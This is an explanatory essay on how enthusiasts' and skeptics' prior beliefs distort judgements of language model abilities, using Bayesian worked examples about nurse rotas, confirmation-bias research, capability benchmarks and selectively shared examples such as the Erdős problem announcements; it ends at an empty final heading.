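# How Prior Beliefs Distort Judgements of What Language Models Can Do

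## Two ways to misjudge a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until it can continue a passage plausibly, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples. Employers, regulators, scientists and private users have to decide what work they can trust a model with, and they often disagree, partly because of what they believed before they looked. People with high and low expectations of language models can watch the same behaviour and draw opposite conclusions.

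Wierda (2026), in *Confirmation bias in AI experimentation*, described a small case to a discussion forum that April. A PhD student needed to fit and plot some data, and used a language model to get the code while Wierda watched. The code worked after ten minutes of exchanges with the model. One of them thought this was great because the job would have taken 30 minutes without the model, while the other thought it was bad because the job would have taken five minutes at most.

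Nobody did the job by hand, so both figures are estimates. Wierda attributes both reactions to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already thinks, and compares them with the placebo and nocebo effects in medicine, where patients feel better or worse because they expect to. But each speaker was talking about their own speed, so both could be right if one programs faster than the other. They would then have compared the model with two different people, which would explain their disagreement but tell a third person little about the model.

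Wierda also lists the stock replies that keep such arguments going. Skeptics say they would have been faster than the AI anyway, and enthusiasts say someone wrote the request badly. Either reply may be true in a particular case. But people can give these replies after almost any result, good or bad, and someone who always does so will never have to change their mind.

### Why a calculator is easier to judge

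A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models with one another or with people. An agent is, roughly, a model that can use software tools and work through a job over many steps, using the result of one step in the next. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, remarks that researchers have struggled to define "agent" since at least the 1990s, but he describes coding agents as agents that both write and execute code. Someone who has tried a chatbot and someone who has given an agent a computer and an afternoon to work may both say that they have "tried AI", though they have tested different things.

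A language model cannot be judged the way a pocket calculator can. A calculator performs a short list of operations that its maker can specify. If it multiplies two seven-digit numbers correctly, it will almost certainly multiply the next two correctly, and a single wrong answer is a good reason to throw it away. A language model accepts any request that a person can put into words, it may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, and its success at one task does not reliably predict success at another that a person would find no harder.

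Even the strongest systems are uneven. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one capability index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (newer versions have since replaced both). In mathematics, Astra set a record of 170. In software engineering, it scored 164 and Fable scored 167, so a mathematician and a programmer could correctly rank the two models in opposite orders.

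### Ability, expectation and error

Performance is how well a system meets the standard of success on a task under the conditions of the test. Competence is the capacity to meet that standard under suitable conditions. If the first version of the student's plotting code had crashed and the third had run, the model's performance on the first attempt would have been a failure, but it would evidently have had the competence to produce working code with some correction. People can observe performance but have to infer competence, and they often dispute the inference.

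A prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence. The claim must be definite, such as "this model will produce a correct plot of this data within ten minutes" rather than "AI is good at coding". If one observer gives the plotting claim a probability of 90% and another gives it 30%, the first is the enthusiast and the second the skeptic. These labels describe expectations about a single claim, so the same person can be an enthusiast about plotting and a skeptic about legal advice.

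An observer overestimates a model by judging its ability to be higher than a fair and sufficiently large test would show, and underestimates it by judging its ability to be lower. If a model succeeded on 70% of several hundred representative plotting jobs, an observer who had predicted 95% overestimated it and one who had predicted 40% underestimated it. The midpoint between two opposing estimates is not necessarily right, since both may be too high or both too low.

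A person is biased when their mistakes repeatedly favour what they expected or wanted, because they treat welcome and unwelcome evidence differently. People can also be wrong without being biased. An observer who sees one lucky session and concludes that the model is reliable has made an honest error, which could as easily have gone the other way and which more sessions will usually correct. One way to check for bias is to ask whether the observer who praised the model would have counted a failure as heavily as the success if the code had failed after ten minutes, and whether the observer who complained would have been just as strict about the five minutes if a colleague had written the code.

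Two people can also disagree without either making a mistake. A physicist who has watched models write a hundred plotting scripts has good grounds for a high prior, and a colleague who has only seen them mangle the output of one obscure instrument has grounds for a lower one. If both see the same session and update exactly as probability theory requires, they will still disagree. Their priors are still open to criticism, and each should be able to say what experience their prior rests on and whether it resembles the case at hand.

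A biased observer, an honest misjudgement of how long plotting takes, or a difference between two people's histories could each explain the ten-minute session. Telling these explanations apart requires a series of judgements, preferably ones that the observers wrote down before they knew the results.

### Liking AI and thinking it capable

In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) places statements about AI on three dimensions. These are more detailed than the division into people for AI and people against it that public argument tends to use, which is a poor guide to how someone will judge a model. Valence is how negative or positive an attitude is, including attitudes to side issues such as the technology industry or capitalism. Effectiveness is how accurate, reliable and capable a speaker takes AI to be. Trajectory is how fast the speaker expects technical progress,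 adoption and impact to happen, and these can move at different speeds. For example, AI might find candidate drugs quickly while patient trials take as long as ever.

Morris uses the dimensions to describe four narratives common in the American media.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow |
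| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

Hype and doom differ in valence, but both involve seeing AI as highly effective. Someone who thinks that AI may kill everyone has to think it is very capable, or will become so, and Morris suggests that doom narratives can therefore lead people to trust current systems too much. Doom and denial both involve hostility to AI but differ on whether it works, so an observer's hostility does not reveal whether they will overestimate or underestimate its abilities. The same person can also express both hype and doom. Morris cites essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as examples of hype, and lists both men among the signatories of a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

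Effectiveness is the dimension that matters for judging a model today. Trajectory concerns the future, so a person can rate present models low and expect rapid improvement without contradiction. Morris's chart merges the two dimensions for simplicity because they go together in most of the narratives, though normalcy is an exception.

The framework is more useful for the questions it raises than for its verdicts, some of which are easy to contest. Morris, who presents the article as personal opinion, holds that all four narratives exaggerate something. Hype overrates current systems and the speed of adoption, doom exaggerates very unlikely events, denial leaves out evidence of usefulness, and normalcy understates the pace of change.

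Morris's main example of normalcy is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Morris takes them to expect relatively slow technical progress. They wrote that they were not trying to understate AI's impact by calling it normal, since electricity and the internet were normal in the same sense. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more explicit in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to change slowly. They wrote this five months after Morris's article, so it doesn't show that Morris misread the original essay, but "slow" no longer describes the technical progress they expect. They also draw a chart with one axis for taking AI's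 potential seriously and another for taking the obstacles to its impact seriously, and they place many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same corner.

Morris's category of denial groups together people with different objections. It includes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who objects to the current technical approach, and the linguist Emily Bender. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) objects that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, and that putting protein-structure prediction, chess programs and chatbots under one name is marketing. A person could accept all of that and still expect a particular model to plot a particular dataset correctly. AI could also work badly and still be adopted too fast, since a firm can replace its staff with a system that does the job worse. Morris sees a tension between those two claims, although the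 framework itself separates adoption from effectiveness. The speed at which ChatGPT gained users shows that people wanted it, which is weaker evidence against denial than the discoveries in mathematics and software security that Morris also cites.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reviews several schemes other researchers use to divide the field, including one by Gilardi and colleagues with narratives of existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks. Morris objects that normalcy would probably count as "balanced" in this scheme, and therefore as the accurate view. The choice of categories can thus determine in advance who looks moderate.

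### What models can do in late 2026

Models now do a good deal of skilled work, but unevenly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's original chart showed the horizon of the leading models doubling every four months. A November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who presented the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warned that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

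The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

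Where success is harder to check, results are weaker. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Kapoor and colleagues had agents write research papers, which expert reviewers rejected. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and research planning, by the standards the group applies to its staff. The leading models averaged 65%. A follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of the six tested met the employee standard.

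OpenAI's figures on its own research show the same mixture inside one company, and an enthusiast and a skeptic could each quote one of them accurately. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) describes coding agents that speed up the work but perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models.

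Forecasters have found errors in both directions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that time horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long when extrapolated from benchmark scores as they are in OpenAI's internal data. The ratio depends on how one converts benchmark scores into hours, and it compares tidy tasks with messy ones, but these factors probably don't explain all of such a large gap.

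Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reported the opposite mistake. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, although the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative.

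## Writing down the claim and the expectation before testing

Cotra could call the January forecasts wrong because they were numbers with a date. Most opinions about language models are less specific. Someone who says that a model "can reason" has not said on which problems, how often or with what help, and so can reconcile that opinion with almost any result.

### Turning "it can reason" into a claim

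Suppose a hospital is considering having a model draw up its nurses' weekly rotas. A rota has to follow many rules at once, about rest between shifts, holidays and who may do which job, so drawing one up is a fair example of what people mean by reasoning. One manager says the model can reason and another says it can't. They need to settle five things before a test could show either of them to be wrong.

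| What they have to settle | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Task population: which tasks the claim covers | All weekly rota requests from the hospital's wards in the past two years |
| Success criterion | A checking program finds no broken rule |
| Required rate | 95% of requests |
| Conditions | One named version of the model, one attempt, a fixed prompt, no other software |
| Comparison | The ward managers' own rotas for the same requests, run through the same program |

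If the claim doesn't specify which tasks it covers, an enthusiast can cite a quiet week in March and a skeptic can cite Christmas. Readers also need a comparison to judge whether 95% is a demanding threshold. If the ward managers break a rule one week in six, they succeed about 83% of the time, so a model that succeeds 90% of the time does better than they do even though it falls short of the claim.

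The claim is much narrower than "it can reason", and the skeptic may object that a model could pass the test without reasoning. The skeptic should then say which rotas a system that doesn't reason would get wrong, so that the two of them can test those too. If the skeptic can't name any, they disagree only about what "reasoning" means.

Each of them then writes down a probability for the claim and a result that would change that probability. Researchers call it preregistration when they record the full plan for a test and its analysis in advance, but a dated email between two managers provides much of the same benefit.

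### What one failure should do

The enthusiast gives the claim a probability of 0.9 and the skeptic gives it 0.1. For simplicity, suppose the model succeeds on either 95% of requests, as claimed, or half of them. They pick one request at random, and the model's rota breaks a rule. This failure has probability 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.1.

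Bayes' rule is the theorem that tells a person how far evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

"Posterior" means after the evidence. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.1, so the enthusiast goes from 9:1 to 0.9:1, a probability of about 0.47, and the skeptic goes from 1:9 to 1:90, a probability of about 0.01. A success has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9, so it raises both probabilities.

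| | Before | After one failure | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 90% | 47% | 94% |
| Skeptic | 10% | 1% | 17% |

After the failure, the enthusiast and the skeptic both cut their odds by a factor of ten, although the enthusiast drops 43 percentage points and the skeptic only nine. The smaller drop therefore doesn't mean that the skeptic took less notice of the failure. The enthusiast's odds are still 81 times the skeptic's, so they disagree as much as before on this scale, and it will take more rotas to bring them together.

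The table shows what each could sensibly have written down. The enthusiast might say, "One failure and I'll no longer bet on it." Four successes in a row would raise the skeptic's confidence from 10% to 59%, so the skeptic might say, "Four in a row and I'll think it more likely than not." Both promises depend on drawing the requests at random, rather than taking them from, say, four quiet weeks in March.

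### Blaming the prompt

The enthusiast now rereads the prompt, finds it unclear, and says that even a model that met the claim would fail 30% of the time with a prompt like that. Raising that probability of failure from 0.05 to 0.3 changes the likelihood ratio to 0.6 and the posterior to about 0.84, which is 37 percentage points higher than it would be without the excuse.

It may also be true. Any test of an ability depends on auxiliary factors, which are things other than the ability that raise or lower performance, such as the wording of the request. The psychologist Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, sets out how a rational person would divide the blame between a central hypothesis and an auxiliary one. Let h be the hypothesis that the model has the ability and a the hypothesis that the prompt was adequate. In the simplest case, a failure is impossible if both are true and certain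 otherwise. The probability of h after a failure is then

P(h | failure) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

where P(a | h) is the probability that the prompt was adequate, supposing the model has the ability. An enthusiast who starts with P(h) = 0.9 and is 90% sure of the prompt should fall to 0.47. One who is only 50% sure of the prompt should fall no further than 0.82. Strong believers who push the blame onto a doubtful auxiliary are therefore doing what probability theory tells them to do, with no need for a motive. But the 50% has to be the doubt they had before the rota failed. An enthusiast who approved the prompt on Monday can't discover on Tuesday that it was always a coin toss, unless rereading it turns up something specific.

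Gershman's astronomical examples show how hard it is to tell a good excuse from a bad one at the time. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, and in 1845 Le Verrier and Adams attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet. Observers found that planet, Neptune, the next year. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without it. Both proposals protected Newton's theory and gave astronomers a planet to look for.

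The enthusiast can do the same by rewriting the prompt and trying it on a fresh request. After approving the new prompt, the enthusiast again assigns failure a probability of 0.05, so a second failure would lower the enthusiast's confidence from 0.84 to 0.35. If the enthusiast then finds fault with the new prompt too, the skeptic can fairly ask what prompt the enthusiast would ever accept.

An unclear prompt would make a weak model fail more often too, which people more easily forget to check. If it spoils about a quarter of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, the probability of failure rises from 0.05 to 0.3 if the claim is true and from 0.5 to about 0.63 if it is false. The enthusiast should then end with a 0.81 probability that the claim is true, rather than 0.84. The difference is small here, but it grows with each failure that someone explains away under only one of these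 two assumptions.

Skeptics also make excuses. After a success, a skeptic may say that the model had seen a nearly identical rota in training, so even a poor model would have got it right 90% of the time. The success then raises the skeptic's confidence from 10% to only 10.5%, when it should otherwise have raised it to 17%. This excuse can also be tested, by using requests that the hospital wrote after the model's training ended.

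### Using a belief as evidence for itself

Some results are hard to classify. Suppose that in a week with too few nurses to cover every shift, the model leaves one shift open and adds a note asking the manager to find cover. The enthusiast considers this good sense, and the skeptic a dodge. If a good model and a poor one would do this equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and neither of them should change their opinion of the model.

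An enthusiast may reason that the model is good at this task, so its unclear note was probably good sense, so the note is another success, so the model is even better than they thought. The first inference is fine, because what a person knows about a model is a reasonable guide to its unclear work. The last inference is circular, because the enthusiast counted the note as a success only because they already believed the model was good, so the note can't support that belief.

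This error compounds quickly. Suppose the enthusiast starts at odds of 2:1 (67%) and the skeptic at 1:2 (33%), and each counts ten results of this kind as 2 to 1 evidence for their own side. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, so the enthusiast ends at 2048:1 and the skeptic at 1:2048. Both are now more than 99.9% sure, in opposite directions, even though the results contained no information about the claim.

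Real evidence is seldom so uninformative, but informative evidence doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In *First Impressions Matter*, the economists Rabin and Schrag (1999) modelled confirmation bias mathematically. In their model, a person with this bias becomes overconfident, can be more likely wrong than right about the hypothesis they favour, and may end up nearly certain of something false. In an experiment on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found support for a related account, in which people with limited memory interpret unclear signals as confirming what they currently believe about an adviser.

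People can check themselves for this before a test. The enthusiast expects the next rota to succeed with probability 0.905, which would raise their belief to 94%, and to fail with probability 0.095, which would lower it to 47%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results average 90%, which is where the enthusiast started. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that beliefs which move in a predictable direction violate it. A manager who already knows that the test will leave them more convinced will not learn from it. The extreme case is a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) call this "inevitable belief reinforcement" in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* and say that no consistent set of probabilities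 allows it.

### The death penalty experiment

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on how people treat evidence against their views. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 who had firm views on the death penalty, half of them supporters and half opponents. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. The researchers varied which research method went with which conclusion, so that a general preference for one method could not explain the results.

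The students rated the studies on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters judged the study that favoured deterrence to be 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, and opponents judged it 1.8 points worse. This tendency to accept welcome evidence and criticise the rest is called biased assimilation. After reading both studies, supporters reported that their belief in deterrence had risen by 1.4 points and opponents that theirs had fallen by 1.8, although everyone had read the same mixed evidence.

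The order of events matters. When opponents had seen only the headline result of the study favouring deterrence, they moved 0.7 points towards its conclusion. They then read about its methods, its critics and the replies, which gave them something to object to, and said the study had left them a point less convinced than before.

Lord and colleagues objected that the students used their slanted ratings "to bolster the very theory or belief" that had produced the slant. The enthusiast does the same in the last inference about the open shift. Lord and colleagues did not blame the students for rating the unwelcome study lower, since anyone would look harder at a report of a herbal cure for cancer.

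Later work has confirmed the slanted ratings but undermined the finding that people's views polarised. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people and found much the same slanted ratings and self-reported polarisation. But they note that replications which compared people's views before and after, instead of asking them how far they had moved, found no polarisation. The original design also had no control group, since every student saw mixed evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they had received. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that true polarisation after mixed evidence occurs, but infrequently.

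So people are likely to give a low mark to a result that contradicts what they expected, but the result may still change their minds a little. None of these experiments tested judgements about language models. If the same is true of those judgements, a hostile review of a test is weak evidence that the test didn't change the reviewer's mind.

### Looking harder at unwelcome results

Part of the slant arises because people put more effort into examining arguments that clash with their beliefs. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on such arguments, search more for ways to refute them, and then judge them weaker.

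In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Kelly asks whether it is wrong to let prior beliefs influence how we judge an argument. He compares two ways in which Cebes, a character from Plato, might reject Socrates' argument that people have immortal souls. Cebes might say that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake somewhere. Or his disbelief might make him read closely enough to find an actual equivocation. In both cases he keeps his opinion because of what he already thought, but in the second he has a reason he can show to anybody. In the first, his opinion depends on the order in which he met the evidence, since whichever side he heard first would have given him grounds to ignore the other.

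A skeptic who works through a successful rota and finds that the checking program ignored the rule about night shifts is in the same position as the careful reader. The finding counts as much as it would if the enthusiast had made it.

Kelly observes that people search for alternative explanations mostly when a result surprises them. If they find a good one, it is reasonable to give the result less weight. But they don't examine the results they expected in the same way, so rival explanations of those results stay undiscovered. A skeptic who checks ten successes and no failures will find only violations the program missed, and not the false alarms that made good rotas look bad. The skeptic can avoid this by deciding beforehand how long to spend checking each rota, and spending that long whatever the outcome.

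### When two people can reasonably move apart

Jern and colleagues showed that polarisation need not be irrational, although many psychologists had taken it as proof of irrationality. Two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One concludes that Smith is the better player and the other that Jones is, because they have different beliefs about who is playing white. Similarly, two people can agree that a piece of work is excellent and disagree about whether the model or the person typing the prompts deserves the credit.

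Their account of the death penalty experiment is less obvious. Suppose that a study finds the truth nine times in ten when the experts' consensus is right, but could come out either way when the consensus is wrong, because researchers lean towards what they expect. Two studies that contradict each other are then a sign that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks it 80% likely that the death penalty deters crime, Bob thinks it 20% likely, and each believes that most experts disagree with them. The conflicting studies make both more inclined to think that the experts are mistaken. So, without breaking any rule of probability, Alice goes from 80% to about 88% and Bob from 20% to about 12%.

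Jern and colleagues claim only that the data cannot rule out that the Stanford students thought like this. In their own experiment, 417 people learned how common four invented diseases were and then saw two contradictory test results for a patient. For some of them, one result pointed to a rare disease and was probably a mistake, so they should have become more confident in their first diagnosis. Of those who were reminded that both tests could not be right, 43% became more confident, against 22% in a control condition. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. So people are somewhat sensitive to what probability theory requires, but they often get it wrong. Gershman considers it unresolved whether people are rational in this way. The philosopher Mandelbaum thinks that they mostly are not, and that belief change works more like an immune system protecting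 the self.

Jern and colleagues prove that if people agree on how probable each result is if a claim is true, and how probable if it is false, the same result can never rationally move their beliefs in opposite directions. The two managers agreed on 0.05 and 0.5 for these probabilities. If they had left the numbers open, each could have filled them in afterwards based on private assumptions about prompts, training data or the other's good faith, and an observer could not have told whether their views had diverged rationally or through bias.

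### Motives on both sides

People in these arguments are quick to explain each other's opinions by what they stand to gain. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues (2026), philosophers and students in a Boston University lab, do this for both camps. They advise discounting predictions by the leaders of AI companies, who profit if the public believes them, though the leaders may well be sincere. Most of their essay concerns the critics. Teachers, writers and artists could lose status and their sense of who they are, as well as income, if AI can cheaply do the work that set them apart. In some circles, opposing AI also signals which side a person is on. The group thinks these pressures lead critics to accept weak arguments and repeat accurate but incomplete facts.

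A preprint, *The Cognitive Biases Behind Inflationary and Deflationary Claims about Large Language Models*, adds causes that have less to do with money: wishful thinking, cognitive dissonance (the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash), and the illusion of understanding, in which people think they know how something works until they have to explain it. That illusion could affect people on either side. Both "it thinks as we do" and "it only predicts the next word" can feel like a full explanation to someone who could not say what either implies for a task such as drawing up a nurses' rota.

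All of this is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In their preprint, Kumar and colleagues offer no data and claim only that these biases *may* shape extreme views. The nearest measurements come from politics, where *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) pooled many experiments and found partisan bias of about the same size in American liberals and conservatives, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255. This gives each side of the AI argument a reason to suspect its own bias, but it doesn't show that the two sides are equally biased about language models. To test the claim about threatened professions, someone could ask translators who fear for their jobs and translators who don't to grade the same machine translation.

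The direction of the effect isn't obvious either. A translator worried about their income might belittle the model for comfort or overrate it because they are frightened. A motive that could explain either verdict is of little use in explaining the one they reach.

Proving that someone had a motive for making an argument doesn't show whether the argument is sound. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this about the critics, whose arguments they answer one at a time, and they grant that a threatened professional may also know the work best. Kelly gives the example of the philosopher Robert Nozick, who openly wanted to refute the arguments that people have no free will. Nozick's criticism fails if that wish led him to exaggerate a weakness, but if it led him to a real flaw, the criticism is as good as if it came from someone who had hoped the arguments were sound.

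A company's motives matter when there is nothing to check. If it would announce that its model can write hospital rotas whether or not that were true, the announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the managers should barely change their beliefs. The motives matter much less if the company publishes the requests, the prompts and every rota, including the failures, because the managers can then run the checking program themselves.

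## Choosing the examples

The two hospital managers drew their rota request at random. People who argue about language models in public rarely choose their examples that way. They bring a transcript, a proof or a screenshot that somebody picked, usually because it was striking.

### How examples get picked

Someone may try one request after another until the model does something brilliant or stupid. A company may run hundreds of tests and publish the ones that went well, or rehearse a demonstration until it runs smoothly. Or thousands of people may each try a model once and truthfully post only what surprises them, without anyone having searched for surprising results.

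Sharing alone can badly distort how reliable a model appears. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a model for a rota, and it gets 95% of them right. If half of the 50 people with a bad rota post about it, but only 1% of the 950 with a good one do, readers will see 25 failures and nine or ten successes. Screenshots of chatbots miscounting the r's in "strawberry" spread this way, because people expect anything that can write an essay to count letters correctly.

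On hard problems, success is the surprising result. The mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out that people have little reason to report that their AI tool made no progress on an open problem, and that such reports are less likely to go viral. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he describes "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

### What one example proves

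"The model can write a rota" could mean that it has done so at least once, that it usually does, or that it never fails. A single success proves the first claim but is only weak evidence for the other two, and a single failure disproves only the third.

| Claim | One real success | One real failure |
|---|---|---|
| It can do this at least once | Proves it | Leaves it open |
| It usually does this | Some support, if nobody picked the case | Some evidence against, if nobody picked the case |
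| It never fails at this | Barely supports it | Refutes it |

People tend to claim more than their examples prove. Enthusiasts show that a model succeeded at least once and conclude that it usually succeeds. Skeptics make the same mistake when they treat a failure, which proves only that the model can fail, as proof that it usually fails.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, spells out the claim that AI can do mathematical research: some tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some tasks in some fields with some success rate. A single proof establishes a weak version of this claim, but not a version with "most" in place of "some". Two people discussing the same proof can easily have different versions in mind.

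### Fifty tries each

Suppose a model gets 95% of requests right, and a skeptic tries 50 of them looking for a failure. If the tries are independent, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Now suppose an enthusiast looks for a success by trying 50 requests on a model that gets only 5% right. The same calculation gives a 92% chance of finding one. The enthusiast can then show a genuine success by a terrible model, just as the skeptic can show a genuine failure by an excellent one.

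The examples that the enthusiast and the skeptic choose should barely change anyone else's mind. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to succeed on 95% of requests or on 5%. One success on a randomly drawn request has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, and should raise the reader's confidence in the better model from 50% to 95%. But if the enthusiast made 50 tries and showed only the best, the better model would almost certainly have produced at least one success, and the worse model would have done so 92% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.08, which should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to only 52%. A failure chosen the same way by the skeptic is equally weak evidence for the worse model.

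It therefore helps a lot when people say how many times they tried. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) sometimes includes this information. Bubeck, who works at OpenAI, gave the model the first version of a mathematics paper and asked it to improve the main result. It produced a correct proof that went about halfway to the improvement in the paper's second version. Bubeck adds that this was a first attempt at such an experiment and that he had tried no other paper, so he didn't select this example from many failures. But the volume collects case studies from people who had results to show, so readers can't tell how many other scientists tried GPT-5 and found nothing worth writing up.

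### Failures that later models fix

The economist Gary Smith has been collecting chatbot failures for years, and the statistician Andrew Gelman discussed some of them in January 2026 in *Retroactively Validated Hype*. In one, Abhijit Mahabal described a chess variant to OpenAI's o1 model. Knights and bishops swap both their starting squares and their moves, so only the names change. The model praised the variant's "fresh layer of complexity". Smith then asked a chatbot about tic-tac-toe on a board turned by 90 degrees, which changes nothing, and it recommended turning the board to the left if he wanted to challenge expert players.

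Gelman suggests that AI hype differs from most scientific hype in that a company says its model can do something it can't, and a year later some version of the claim is true. Gelman's readers supplied examples by repeating the tests. One reported that GPT-5.2 detected the chess trick immediately. Another found that the fast version of Gemini 3 failed but the slower "thinking" version identified the mistake. A third got Gemini 3 Pro to explain that the turned board was identical to the original.

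These retests show that newer models can solve the puzzles. Smith's complaint, however, was about what companies were selling at the time, and the retests don't make the old advertisements true of the old models. They also don't show how often newer models fail on new puzzles of the same kind. As one reader noted, the chess example was on the internet by then, so a model could have got the answer from there. Developers are also most likely to fix famous failures, so retesting those favours the model, just as Smith's search favoured the skeptic.

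A fairer retest would use 100 new, unpublished game variants. Half of them should really change the game, so that a model can't pass by always answering that nothing has changed. This would measure how often models fail such puzzles, but it wouldn't show what failing at disguised tic-tac-toe implies about other work.

### The Erdős announcement

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Mark Sellke of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten of these problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

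GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on the website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing and that Weil's post disappeared.

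The ten examples were real examples of literature search, which GPT-5 was very good at. Bubeck and colleagues, who described the work correctly a month later, report that the answer to one problem was in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and that most of the proof was in an earlier paper in German. Tao, Bloom and others also began posting searches in which models had found nothing, so the website started to record some failures too. Scientific American reported that AI helped move about 100 problems to "solved" over the following months, mostly through literature search.

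A skeptic who concluded that models could only look up proofs was soon wrong too. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system translated them into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of the problems had already appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team, while others were open but minor and could be solved with known methods. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved four open problems by itself in a study of 700.

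That study also produced a larger number, 13 out of 700, which someone could easily misquote as a success rate for proofs, repeating Weil's confusion. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against this reading because the 13 include solutions that the system found in the literature, and the 700 are problems that the website merely labelled as open.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom, who had corrected the October announcement, called the AI solutions to this and two other well-known problems "a watershed moment".

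### Counting the attempts

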